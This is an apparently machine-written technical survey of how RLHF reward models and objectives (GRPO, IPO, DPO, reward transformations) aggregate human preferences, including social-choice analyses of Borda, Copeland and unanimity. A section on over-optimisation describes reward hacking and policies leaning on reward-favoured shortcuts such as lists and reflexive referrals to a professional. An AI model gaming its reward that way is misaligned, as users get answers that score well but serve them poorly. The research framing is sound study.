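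Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards has the same effect as multiplying the KL weight λ by that standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where the rewards are close together, and it weakens further as the policy puts more of its probability on one response. GRPO's penalty also behaves like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so the exponential formula no longer applies. They find that for a question with two possible answers, the better one ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + λ²). At λ = 0.04, the default in a widely used training library when they wrote, this minimum is 99.8%, however small the difference in reward. If GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation and uses the ordinary KL penalty, its objective becomes close to the standard one, and the scale of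 each prompt's rewards matters again.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, does not normalise rewards within each prompt. Suppose a developer using PPO subtracts the mean of a whole batch of rewards and divides by the batch's standard deviation before applying the KL penalty. This removes the common scale, but the film gap is still twice the medicine gap.

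This normalisation also lets the separate zeros affect the policy. If the two medicine answers score 0 and 1, and the two film answers score 0 and 2, the standard deviation is 0.83 and the gaps become 1.2 and 2.4. If the film answers score 10 and 12 instead, the predicted choices don't change, but the standard deviation is 5.3 and the gaps shrink to 0.19 and 0.38. The KL penalty is then more than six times as strong relative to the reward.

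| Method | Zero of each prompt | Scale of each prompt | Shape within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n samples | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| GRPO, groups of two | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| GRPO, larger groups | No effect | No effect | Matters |
| Standard objective with a fixed λ | No effect | Matters | Matters |
| PPO with batch-wide normalisation | Can change the strength of the penalty | Matters | Matters |

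### When nearly everyone agrees

As described earlier, the KL penalty can't restrain the policy on a pair where one response always wins. To study this problem, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote a more general objective in terms of choice probabilities:

maximise over π: E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison pool, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ converts probabilities into log-odds, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Log-odds rise steeply as probabilities approach 1, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 91%.

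Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p. The reward for a response is then its average win rate against the pool, also called its Borda score, which can't exceed 1. Suppose there are two responses, each making up half of the pool and half of the reference policy's output, and everyone prefers the first. If a response compared with itself counts as a tie, the Borda scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The best policy produces the first response 62% of the time if λ is 1 and 99% of the time if λ is 0.1. If Ψ were the log-odds instead, the best policy would produce the first response 100% of the time for either value of λ.

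They also ran small simulations with a handful of abstract options and no language model. When there were three options, each pair was judged once and the judgments formed a consistent ranking, DPO gave all the probability to the top option at every value of λ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when λ was large. DPO also drove an option's probability to zero if it had no wins in the data. Responses with no wins are common in language model data, because most responses appear in only one comparison.

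IPO avoids infinite gaps by giving up some information about the strength of preferences. Its loss pushes the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses towards 1/(2λ). As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, this target is the same for every pair, which amplifies weak preferences and dampens strong ones. If several people judge the same pair, disagreement lowers the effective target, so a response that wins 80% of its judgments gets a gap of 0.6 times the original target. If each pair has only one judgment, a pair that differs by a typo gets the same gap as a pair that differs by a dangerous error, unless the network generalises from other pairs.

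The optimal policy also depends on the pool of responses used for comparison. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the optimal IPO policy as an explicit function of the choice probabilities, the reference policy and the way developers sample responses for comparison. In the invented counts for the medicine question, the referral beat the wrong dose 90% of the time, and the right dose beat the wrong dose 93% of the time. Against a pool of wrong doses, replacing a referral with a right dose raises the win rate by only 0.03. With the same preferences but a pool of referrals, it raises the win rate by 0.20, because the right dose beats a referral 70% of the time and a referral ties with itself, which counts as 50%.

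Responses outside the comparison data cause a further problem. IPO's loss controls the ratio between the probabilities of compared responses but not their total. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the KL penalty fails here too, because there are usually too few comparisons to determine the policy. In the two-response example with λ = 1, probabilities of 62% and 38% minimise the loss, but so do 6.2% and 3.8%, with the other 90% on a third response that no one compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique only if the comparison pool covers every response the reference policy can produce.

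Another remedy is to bring back the reward models that DPO had made unnecessary. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) trains the policy to match the rewards from a family of reward models. It found that this made the policy more robust to shifts in the preference data while keeping DPO's simple training.

### Reshaping the reward on purpose

Developers can also choose a nonaffine transformation deliberately. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from a goal for the policy: it should write what the reference policy would write if one kept only the good responses. By Bayes' rule, such a policy is proportional to

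π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y)

Raising the second factor to the power 1/λ lets the developer control how strongly training favours good responses. This matches the exponential formula if the reward is log P(good | x, y). Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a benchmark response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with r₀(x) as the benchmark's reward, the transformed reward is

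log σ(r(x, y) − r₀(x))

The transformed reward rises almost in step with the original reward well below the benchmark, and is nearly flat well above it. Suppose two responses beat the benchmark 99% and 99.9% of the time, and λ is 1. Optimising the original reward multiplies the odds of producing the better one by 10, while optimising the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01.

The transformation makes gambles less attractive. In the fitted utilities for the medicine question, the referral is 72% of the way from the wrong dose to the right one. If the referral is the benchmark, the transformed reward moves it to 82%. A policy trained on this reward would therefore need a higher chance of getting the dose right before giving one instead of a referral.

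Subtracting the benchmark's reward is essential because a nonlinear transformation of the reward depends on where each prompt's zero is set. Adding 3 to all three utilities fitted earlier would not change any predicted choice, but without the subtraction, it would shrink the transformed gap between the wrong and right doses from 1.5 to 0.2.

 

In Wang and colleagues' tests, applying the log-sigmoid curve without first subtracting the benchmark's reward gave worse results than no transformation. The subtraction alone made no difference, as the exponential formula predicts.

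They trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The benchmark for harmlessness was a stock refusal, and for helpfulness it was the estimated 85th percentile of the model's own responses to the prompt. At every level of KL divergence, the transformed reward gave higher win rates over the starting model than the untransformed reward did. The policy also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models favoured, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. One of the two helpfulness measures counted responses that beat the 85th percentile, which favours the transformed reward because the transformation targets that threshold. The other measure, direct comparisons by a larger PaLM 2 model, doesn't have this bias and gave the same result.

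The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one response beats the benchmarks for helpfulness and harmlessness 90% of the time each, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. The sums of their log-odds are equal, so training on the original rewards favours neither. If the two judgments are independent, the balanced response has an 81% chance of being good in both respects, and the other has a 45% chance. Adding the transformed rewards therefore favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

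None of this recovers the shape of anyone's utility. Moving from a 99% to a 99.9% win rate may be a trivial improvement or may remove a rare disaster, and we can't tell which from the win rates. Wang and colleagues' curve gives it little value because of how they define a good response.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person than to a well-fed one. For a threshold τ and a penalty factor k, the transformed reward is

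k · (r − τ) if r ≤ τ, and log(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

They applied it to the harmlessness reward of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and left the helpfulness reward alone. They chose k = 2 and τ = 0 by searching over a few settings. Excluding ties, the new policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons, as judged by a larger Gemma model. Flattening the reward above the threshold made little difference. Setting k to 1 reduced harmlessness slightly and helpfulness severely, because the model often avoided answering.

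Doubling the slope below the threshold also gives harmlessness more weight overall, which may explain part of the gain. The threshold is the same for every prompt, but comparisons don't determine where each prompt's zero lies, so an acceptable answer to one prompt and a harmful answer to another may both get a reward of 0.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues show that accuracy alone does not predict how well the model will train a policy. The sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter, particularly as they affect the reward variance, which measures how widely rewards spread across the policy's current responses. If the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy and training is slow.

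"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance in reward across the policy's responses. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The theorem assumes idealised training with exact gradients and very small steps. The paper also proves, in a simpler setting where each response has its own adjustable probability, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training is faster with the inaccurate model because it gives a high reward to one good response and much lower rewards to everything else.

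To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on several rewards, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. Some of the rewards came from models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. Another was the ground truth with the gaps between scores compressed but the ranking of responses unchanged. They put all the rewards on a common scale before using them for training.

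| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the ground-truth score significantly more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the ground truth. After one epoch, the correlation with improvement in the ground-truth score was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation partly reflects the inclusion of the compressed reward, so it is not evidence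 that accuracy does harm.

The compressed reward contains no ranking errors, so this experiment isolates the effect of the gaps. A developer who checked only the reward's ranking accuracy would have found no errors.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. A reward that separates right doses from all other answers gives a useful signal to a policy that sometimes gets the dose right, but almost none to a policy that never does. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model varied from one policy to another. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest gains in the ground-truth reward.

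### Over-optimisation and prediction error

A reward model can also mispredict what people would choose. Training then produces responses that score well but that people dislike, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. The best-known early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes that study as optimising policies against a learned reward, evaluating them with a stronger one, and measuring how the gap between the two rewards grew.

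Later experiments still find the problem. In Razin and colleagues' longer runs, the ground-truth score levelled off sooner under learned rewards and sometimes fell. This happened especially with reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses. Wang and colleagues found that training on the sum of the original rewards gave worse results once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

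Tang and colleagues prove a bound that explains why distance matters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's expected reward is at most

√(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution)

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy's responses have moved from that distribution. Suppose the reward model's typical error is 0.1 and training raises the probability of one kind of response from 1% to 50%. The first factor is then about 5, so the error could reach 0.5. The KL divergence for the same change is only 1.6, while the chi-squared divergence is 24. This is some reason to penalise the chi-squared divergence directly, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a chi-squared form of preference optimisation to prevent over-optimisation.

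The way developers calculate the KL penalty can weaken it further. They estimate it from the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two policies, and often clip extreme values to keep training stable. If they cap the logarithm at 5, a response that has become 22,000 times as likely incurs the same penalty as one that has become 148 times as likely. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more data does not remove.

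A developer can find and fix prediction error in a way that doesn't work for errors of scale and shape. If people compare responses from the trained policy and the reward model predicts their choices badly, training it on more such comparisons should help. The medicine and film rewards would pass this test because they predict people's choices correctly, even though they convert win rates into utilities wrongly.

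Experiments that use one reward model to evaluate another can also miss this kind of error. If the evaluating model's scale varies between prompts because it was trained on comparisons, a policy that neglects the medicine question in favour of films may score well under both models.

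## What one learned utility represents when people disagree

Developers usually train reward models on choices from many labelers, using a standard loss that ignores who made each choice. Pooling the choices does no harm if the labelers share one utility and differ only in their errors. But when labelers want different things, fitting still produces a single utility. The logistic loss determines how their conflicting preferences are combined, and developers rarely choose that rule on purpose.

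### The order of average win rates

Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. Response A says no bluntly, B says no gently, and C lists some considerations without giving advice. Of the potential judges, 65% rank the responses A, B, C. The other 35% dislike bluntness and rank them B, C, A. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, A beats B 65% of the time, A beats C 65% of the time, and B beats C every time.

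If there are unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, and each response has its own utility, the fitted Bradley-Terry utilities are 0 for A, 0.08 for B and −1.51 for C. B ranks first, although A would win a majority vote against either B or C.

The fitted order is the order of the Borda scores, the probabilities that each response beats one drawn at random from the comparison pool. Against the other two responses, A wins 65% of the time on average, B 67.5% and C 17.5%. The proof starts from the condition that each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins. If the two responses in every comparison are independent draws from the same pool, this means that at the optimum

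Borda(y) = average over z in the pool of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. Every term increases with t, so f does too, and it is the same function for every response. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted utility.

The proof assumes that each response has its own free utility, that the choice probabilities are exact and that a finite optimum exists. It doesn't assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model. Several people rediscovered the equation after Zermelo, but Halpern and colleagues note that they all assumed the model was right. Anderson and colleagues published something close to the general version in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in 2023.

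Training with a KL penalty keeps this order, in the sense that responses with higher Borda scores gain more probability relative to the reference policy. It can also turn a small gap in fitted utility into a large change in the odds. With the KL weight λ at 0.25, the fitted gap of 0.08 raises the odds of B over A by 36%. With λ at 0.02, it multiplies them by almost 50.

Borda scores favour responses that most people find acceptable. Nobody ranks the gentle refusal last, while 35% rank the blunt one last. Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic complaint that Borda scoring can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A preference for inoffensive answers may be reasonable for a chatbot with one policy for everybody, but a developer who wants the majority's favourite will not reliably get it.

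A single score for each response can't represent some disagreements. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. All three have the same Borda score, so the fitted model gives them equal utilities and predicts an even split on every pair. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by training a policy on the choice probabilities instead of on a score for each response.

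### Who wins depends on what else is in the pool

In the example about the loan, whether A or B comes first depends on how often C appears. If c is C's share of the comparison pool, and a response compared with itself counts as a tie, then

Borda(A) − Borda(B) = 0.15 − 0.5c

So B comes first if C makes up more than 30% of the pool, and A comes first if C makes up less. The table gives average win rates against the other responses in the pool. People's preferences are the same in every row.

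| Comparison pool | Share of C | A's win rate | B's win rate | Fitted utility of B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0% | 65% | 35% | −0.62 |
| Two versions of A, one of B, one of C | 25% | 60% | 57% | −0.11 |
| One of each | 33% | 65% | 67.5% | +0.08 |
| One of A, one of B, two versions of C | 50% | 65% | 78% | +0.52 |

Adding a single paraphrase of the blunt answer puts A back in first place. Adding a paraphrase of the non-committal answer, which everybody likes less than B, extends B's lead.

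Letting C matter has some merit. The 35% who dislike bluntness place C between B and A, which suggests they see a big difference between the two, while the 65% place nothing between them. Borda scores treat the number of responses in between as a rough measure of strength of preference. But this number depends on what the language model happened to write. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's samples cluster around a few answers, each phrased in many ways, so the number of versions of each answer reflects sampling and filtering as much as what people want.

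Halpern and colleagues report that in 2025 Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang defined a method as robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the rewards of the others. Standard Bradley-Terry fitting does not meet this definition. They fix this by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other candidate. The loss multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of both responses and adds a ridge penalty. They prove that this version is robust if choice probabilities change smoothly as responses change.

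If A, B and C each represented a third of the space, two versions of A would split A's weight between them, and the fit would match the third row of the table again, apart from the effect of the penalty. The method makes the result stable but not neutral, because somebody has to choose how to measure the distance between responses, and that choice determines how much of the space C represents. A wins if C represents 25% of the space, and B wins if it represents 35%.

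### A mild majority and a strong minority

The people in the previous example never made mistakes, so their choices could reflect the strength of their preferences only through how they ranked the responses. When people do make mistakes, stronger preferences also produce more consistent choices. This gives a minority with strong preferences somewhat more influence on the learned utility, but often less than an average of utilities would give it.

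Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 and 30% prefer B to A by 5, and that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same choice sensitivity. The average utility of A minus that of B is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

so B is better on average. The probability that A wins a comparison is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−5) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514

The fit therefore puts A ahead by 0.055. The example belongs to a family in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), which shows that strengthening the minority's preference does not always put B ahead. If B's supporters preferred it by 1,000, A would still win 51.2% of comparisons. Once A's supporters make up more than 68.4% of the population, A wins most comparisons however strongly the others prefer B.

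Each of B's supporters already picks B 99.3% of the time, which is 49 percentage points from an even split, and the maximum is 50. Each of A's supporters is only 23 points from an even split, but there are more than twice as many of them.

The claim that B is better on average relies on everyone having the same sensitivity. If B's supporters care no more than anyone else but answer more carefully, A is better. The pooled data can't show that there are two groups, because a population in which everyone preferred A by 0.055 would produce the same win rate. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises for any link function that isn't a straight line.

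The same thing happens when a reward model scores responses by their features. Suppose person i's utility is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ_i, and let X be the difference between the features of two compared responses. Matching predicted to observed choices requires fitted weights θ̂ for which

E[σ(X·θ̂) X] = E[σ(X·θ_i) X]

where the average on the right runs over people as well as pairs. If X has a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, a standard identity called Stein's lemma converts each side into weights multiplied by the average slope σ′ of the logistic curve. This leaves

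θ̂ ∝ E[w_i · θ_i], where w_i = E[σ′(X·θ_i)]

The slope σ′ equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that person i picks the first response. It is largest when the person is undecided and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain. So the fit is a weighted average of people's utilities, with the least weight on the people whose choices are most predictable.

Suppose the feature differences X are independent standard Gaussians, and let s be the length of θ_i. Then X·θ_i has standard deviation s. The slope σ′ is only appreciable when X·θ_i is within a few units of zero, and for large s the probability of this is roughly proportional to 1/s. So as θ_i grows, the weight w_i goes to zero, but w_i multiplied by s approaches 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Aouad and colleagues instead conclude that w_i · θ_i goes to zero, and that in the limit the fit therefore ignores the people who care most.

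| Length of θ_i | Weight w_i | Influence on the fit (w_i × length) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.376 |
| 25 | 0.016 | 0.398 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.399 |

Someone whose preferences are five times as strong has 1.8 times the influence, whereas a plain average of utilities would give them five times. This ratio never exceeds 1.93, however strong their preferences become. Strong preferences are therefore severely discounted, but a very decisive person still has about as much influence as someone with one full vote on every pair.

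*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) supports this correction without assuming Gaussian features. It defines the impact of a set of weights as the average change in features when a model with those weights, instead of a coin toss, chooses between two responses. It proves that the impact is bounded, however large the weights. With Gaussian features, the impact is the quantity in the last column of the table, with the same limit of 0.399.

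They also prove that using the pooled fit leaves each person exactly as well off, on average, as picking a labeler at random for each question and copying that person's choice. The result assumes that everyone's utility is linear in fixed features, that the mix of pairs is the same in training and in use, and that the model picks between two responses with its fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities.

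An advantage of bounded influence is that labelers gain nothing by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if labelers make no errors, pooled RLHF gives nobody a reason to misreport a preference. A rule that added up stated utilities would reward people for overstating how much they care.

They then estimated individual preferences for 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot responses. When choices were made nearly deterministic, the pooled fit left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. So did the policy that maximised average utility, so averaging correctly would not have protected everyone either.

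### Following the majority on each pair

Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss, the sign estimator. Minimising it gives the utility whose ranking of the options agrees with as many recorded choices as possible. An ordinary fit penalises a confident wrong prediction more than a less confident one, but the sign estimator penalises all wrong predictions equally.

The method recovers the order of average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric. For a given pair, let g be the average utility gap and g + e one person's gap. Symmetry means that for everyone with a deviation of e, there is someone with −e. The average probability that these two people pick the first response is

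½ · [σ(g + e) + σ(g − e)]

This is above one half exactly when g is positive, so the majority on each pair agrees with the average utility. A utility that matches the majority on as many pairs as possible therefore has the right order.

The standard fit can misrepresent the average preference even when people's preferences are distributed symmetrically around it. In a case based on theirs, half of the population gives citations a weight of 2 and jokes a weight of −1, while the other half gives citations 0 and jokes 1. The average weight is 1 for citations and 0 for jokes. The second group has more influence on the standard fit because its preferences are milder, so the resulting reward model gives jokes 23% of the weight it gives citations. The sign estimator gives jokes a weight of zero, which matches the average.

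Aouad and colleagues assume that deviations from the average utility are symmetric for each response separately, but their proof requires symmetry for the gap between two responses. Imagine three equally common kinds of people whose deviations are +1, 0 and −1 for one response and 0, −1 and +1 for another. Each list is symmetric, but the deviations of the gap, +1, +1 and −2, are not. If the average utilities are equal, people prefer the first response 52.7% of the time. The Gaussian models that economists commonly use for differences in taste satisfy the stronger condition.

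The sign estimator assumes that strong preferences are equally common on both sides, which isn't true in the 70/30 example. The utility gap there is 1 for most people and −5 for the rest. Because the estimator doesn't use strength of preference, it would choose A, just as the standard fit does. The assumption may be least plausible where it matters most, such as when a response slightly amuses many people and deeply offends a few.

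For linear utilities, the method recovers the average weights up to a common scale, so it gets the relative sizes of the gaps right. For utilities of unrestricted form, it recovers only the order, which isn't enough for training with a KL penalty. The error falls only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth curve that they sharpen during training.

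They tested the method on 200 simulated people, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o-mini played each person and gave the probability that the person would prefer one answer to the other, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear utility to each simulated person and treated the average of these utilities as the truth.

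| | Standard fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between learned and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |
| Angle, with the variance between people scaled up 12 times | 74° | 50° |
| Pairs ranked differently, same scaling | 18% | 11% |

The set-up did not force the differences between people to be symmetric, so the improvement is some evidence that the method tolerates asymmetry. An angle of 41° is still a large error. It would produce disagreement on 23% of pairs if the compared responses differed equally in all directions, so the 8% figure depends a good deal on which pairs were in the data. One small language model simulated all 200 people, which may have made them more alike than real labelers.

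They also tried a method that uses labelers' identities to sort them into groups, with a separate reward model for each group. With two groups, the method did better than the standard fit but worse than the sign estimator, and it did worse with three or five groups than with two. Keeping utilities separate also leaves the developer to decide how to combine them.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

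If everyone prefers one response to another, the first should get the higher reward. Social choice theorists call this condition unanimity or Pareto optimality. The Bradley-Terry fit satisfies it when every response has its own free utility and people's rankings are consistent. Anyone who prefers the worse response to a third response also prefers the better response to that third response, so the better response has the higher Borda score.

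This guarantee disappears in a real reward model, which computes every score from one set of network weights. In 2024, Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that a learned reward that is linear in fixed features can violate unanimity, even if every person's own utility is linear in the same features. Micha (2025) summarises the results in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. The failure affects the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses. Rewards learned with these losses can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to follow the majority on every pair whenever some available reward can do so.

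A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how it happens. Four responses differ in detail and warmth, both measured relative to response C. For 60% of people, utility is detail plus warmth. The other 40% want less detail and don't care about warmth. Everyone always picks the response they prefer, and all six pairs of responses are compared equally often.

| | Detail | Warmth | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted reward |
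|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 8 | −5 | 0.504 |
| B | 3 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 0.255 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.007 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but C gets the higher reward. The fitted weights are 0.093 for detail and 0.013 for warmth. They come mainly from the five disputed pairs, where the responses differ widely and the more detailed one wins 60% of the time. C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly hardly affects the loss.

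The reversed gap in the table is tiny, but the reward model applies the same weights to responses that nobody compared. If one response is 10 units warmer than another and 5 units less detailed, both groups prefer the warmer response by 5, but the reward model scores it 0.34 lower.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When people disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large utility gap in either direction, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are common, or between very different responses, then have the most influence on how the limited weight is allocated.

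Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. Three voters and two features are enough to produce a failure. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers of fixed size.

The proofs of these theorems start with a fixed model and construct a dataset on which it violates unanimity. For polynomials of degree 10, for example, the construction uses 112 carefully placed responses. So no fixed model size guarantees unanimity on every dataset, but a large reward model may still satisfy it on a developer's data.

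Changing the data can restore the guarantee for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds, even for pairs that nobody compared, if the differences between compared responses point equally in all directions and have the same length. By symmetry, for weights of a given size, the loss from each person then depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and that person's own. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, turning them in the direction that everyone favours would bring them closer to every person's weights and reduce everyone's loss, so they could not have been optimal.

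The developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the feature differences before computing the loss. Covering all directions equally may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Both conditions matter, because unanimity can fail when the lengths vary, even if the directions are uniform.

Even this ideal dataset doesn't guarantee majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If a share p of people have one set of weights and the rest have another, majority consistency requires the reward to switch entirely from one set to the other as p passes 50%, when a compromise may be better.

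Another approach builds the conditions into the fitting. Ge and colleagues' method ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes, allowing only rankings that respect unanimous preferences and that a linear reward can represent. According to Micha, it satisfies both conditions. But its running time grows quickly with the number of responses, and it returns nothing if no linear reward respects every unanimous preference.

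*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that requirement by adding a separate correction to each response's linear reward. Its program satisfies unanimity and majority consistency while keeping the corrections small. Only the linear part can score a new response, so the program also penalises it for each pair it would get wrong without the corrections.

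They tested the linear part on data from experiments in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They used one linear reward for all 2,000 statements, which spanned 500 topics.

| | Unanimous pairs reversed | Majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The first column suggests that ordinary fitting rarely reverses unanimous preferences in practice, at least among five people. The second shows much more frequent departures from the majority, though some of these may be reasonable compromises. The test counts errors on the same rankings the methods were fitted to, with 768 features available, so the new method's advantage could be much smaller on new statements.

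### The case for one label per pair

RLHF's practical success is a little surprising if it can pass over a response that beats every other in a majority vote. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation, which is that developers usually pay for only one judgment of each pair. They prove that if every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label and each response's utility can be set independently, the fitted utilities rank first any response that won all its comparisons. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the fitted utilities reproduce it.

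This again follows from the matching condition. With one label per pair, the fitted utilities rank responses by number of wins, and an undefeated response has the most wins. An undefeated response has no finite best-fitting utility, but a small ridge penalty makes the utility finite without changing the order.

However, the theorem concerns the response that wins in the recorded labels, which may not be the population's majority winner. Suppose a different random person judges each pair of answers to the question about the loan. The blunt answer, A, is the majority winner, but it wins both of its comparisons only 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). B wins both of its comparisons 35% of the time. In the remaining 23% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same utility. If one person judges all three pairs, A comes first 65% of the time, because 65% of people prefer it.

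The other conditions are also hard to meet. Many datasets contain only one pair for each prompt, so there is no set of responses from which to pick a winner. Even where labelers rank several responses, as they did for InstructGPT, the reward model doesn't set each response's utility independently. If it treats the blunt answers to thousands of similar prompts alike, it fits their overall win rate, which again produces something like the Borda order. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a side effect of limiting each comparison to one labeler.

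They recommend that developers who can afford several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the results. If each response has its own free utility and every labeler gives a complete ranking, the fitted order is the Copeland order, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. This order satisfies unanimity and always puts a majority winner first. In the example, A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none, whatever their shares of the pool.

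Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce labels to a majority vote, treating disagreement as noise. These systems then record a 51 to 49 split the same way as a 99 to 1 split. Because this discards the win rates, the gaps between the fitted utilities depend on how many majority votes each response won and on the strength of the regularisation.

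## How much average utility can be lost

In the 70/30 example, pooling everyone's choices favoured a response that was worse on average than the alternative. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how large such a loss can get. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average, but for some populations it delivers little more than half.

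### A measure from voting theory

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 as a way to compare voting rules. Voters have utilities but submit only rankings, which don't record how strong their preferences are. Suppose 51% of voters value A at 0.001 and B at 0, while the other 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins the vote, although B's average utility is about 960 times as high.

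Researchers usually exclude cases this extreme by requiring each voter's utilities to add up to 1, but the guarantees remain weak. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) recounts that with m options, the lowest distortion any deterministic rule can guarantee is of order m². Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, achieves this, while the Borda and Copeland rules have no finite bound. Even rules that pick the winner partly at random have a distortion of at least order √m. A prompt has so many possible responses that these guarantees are useless for a language model.

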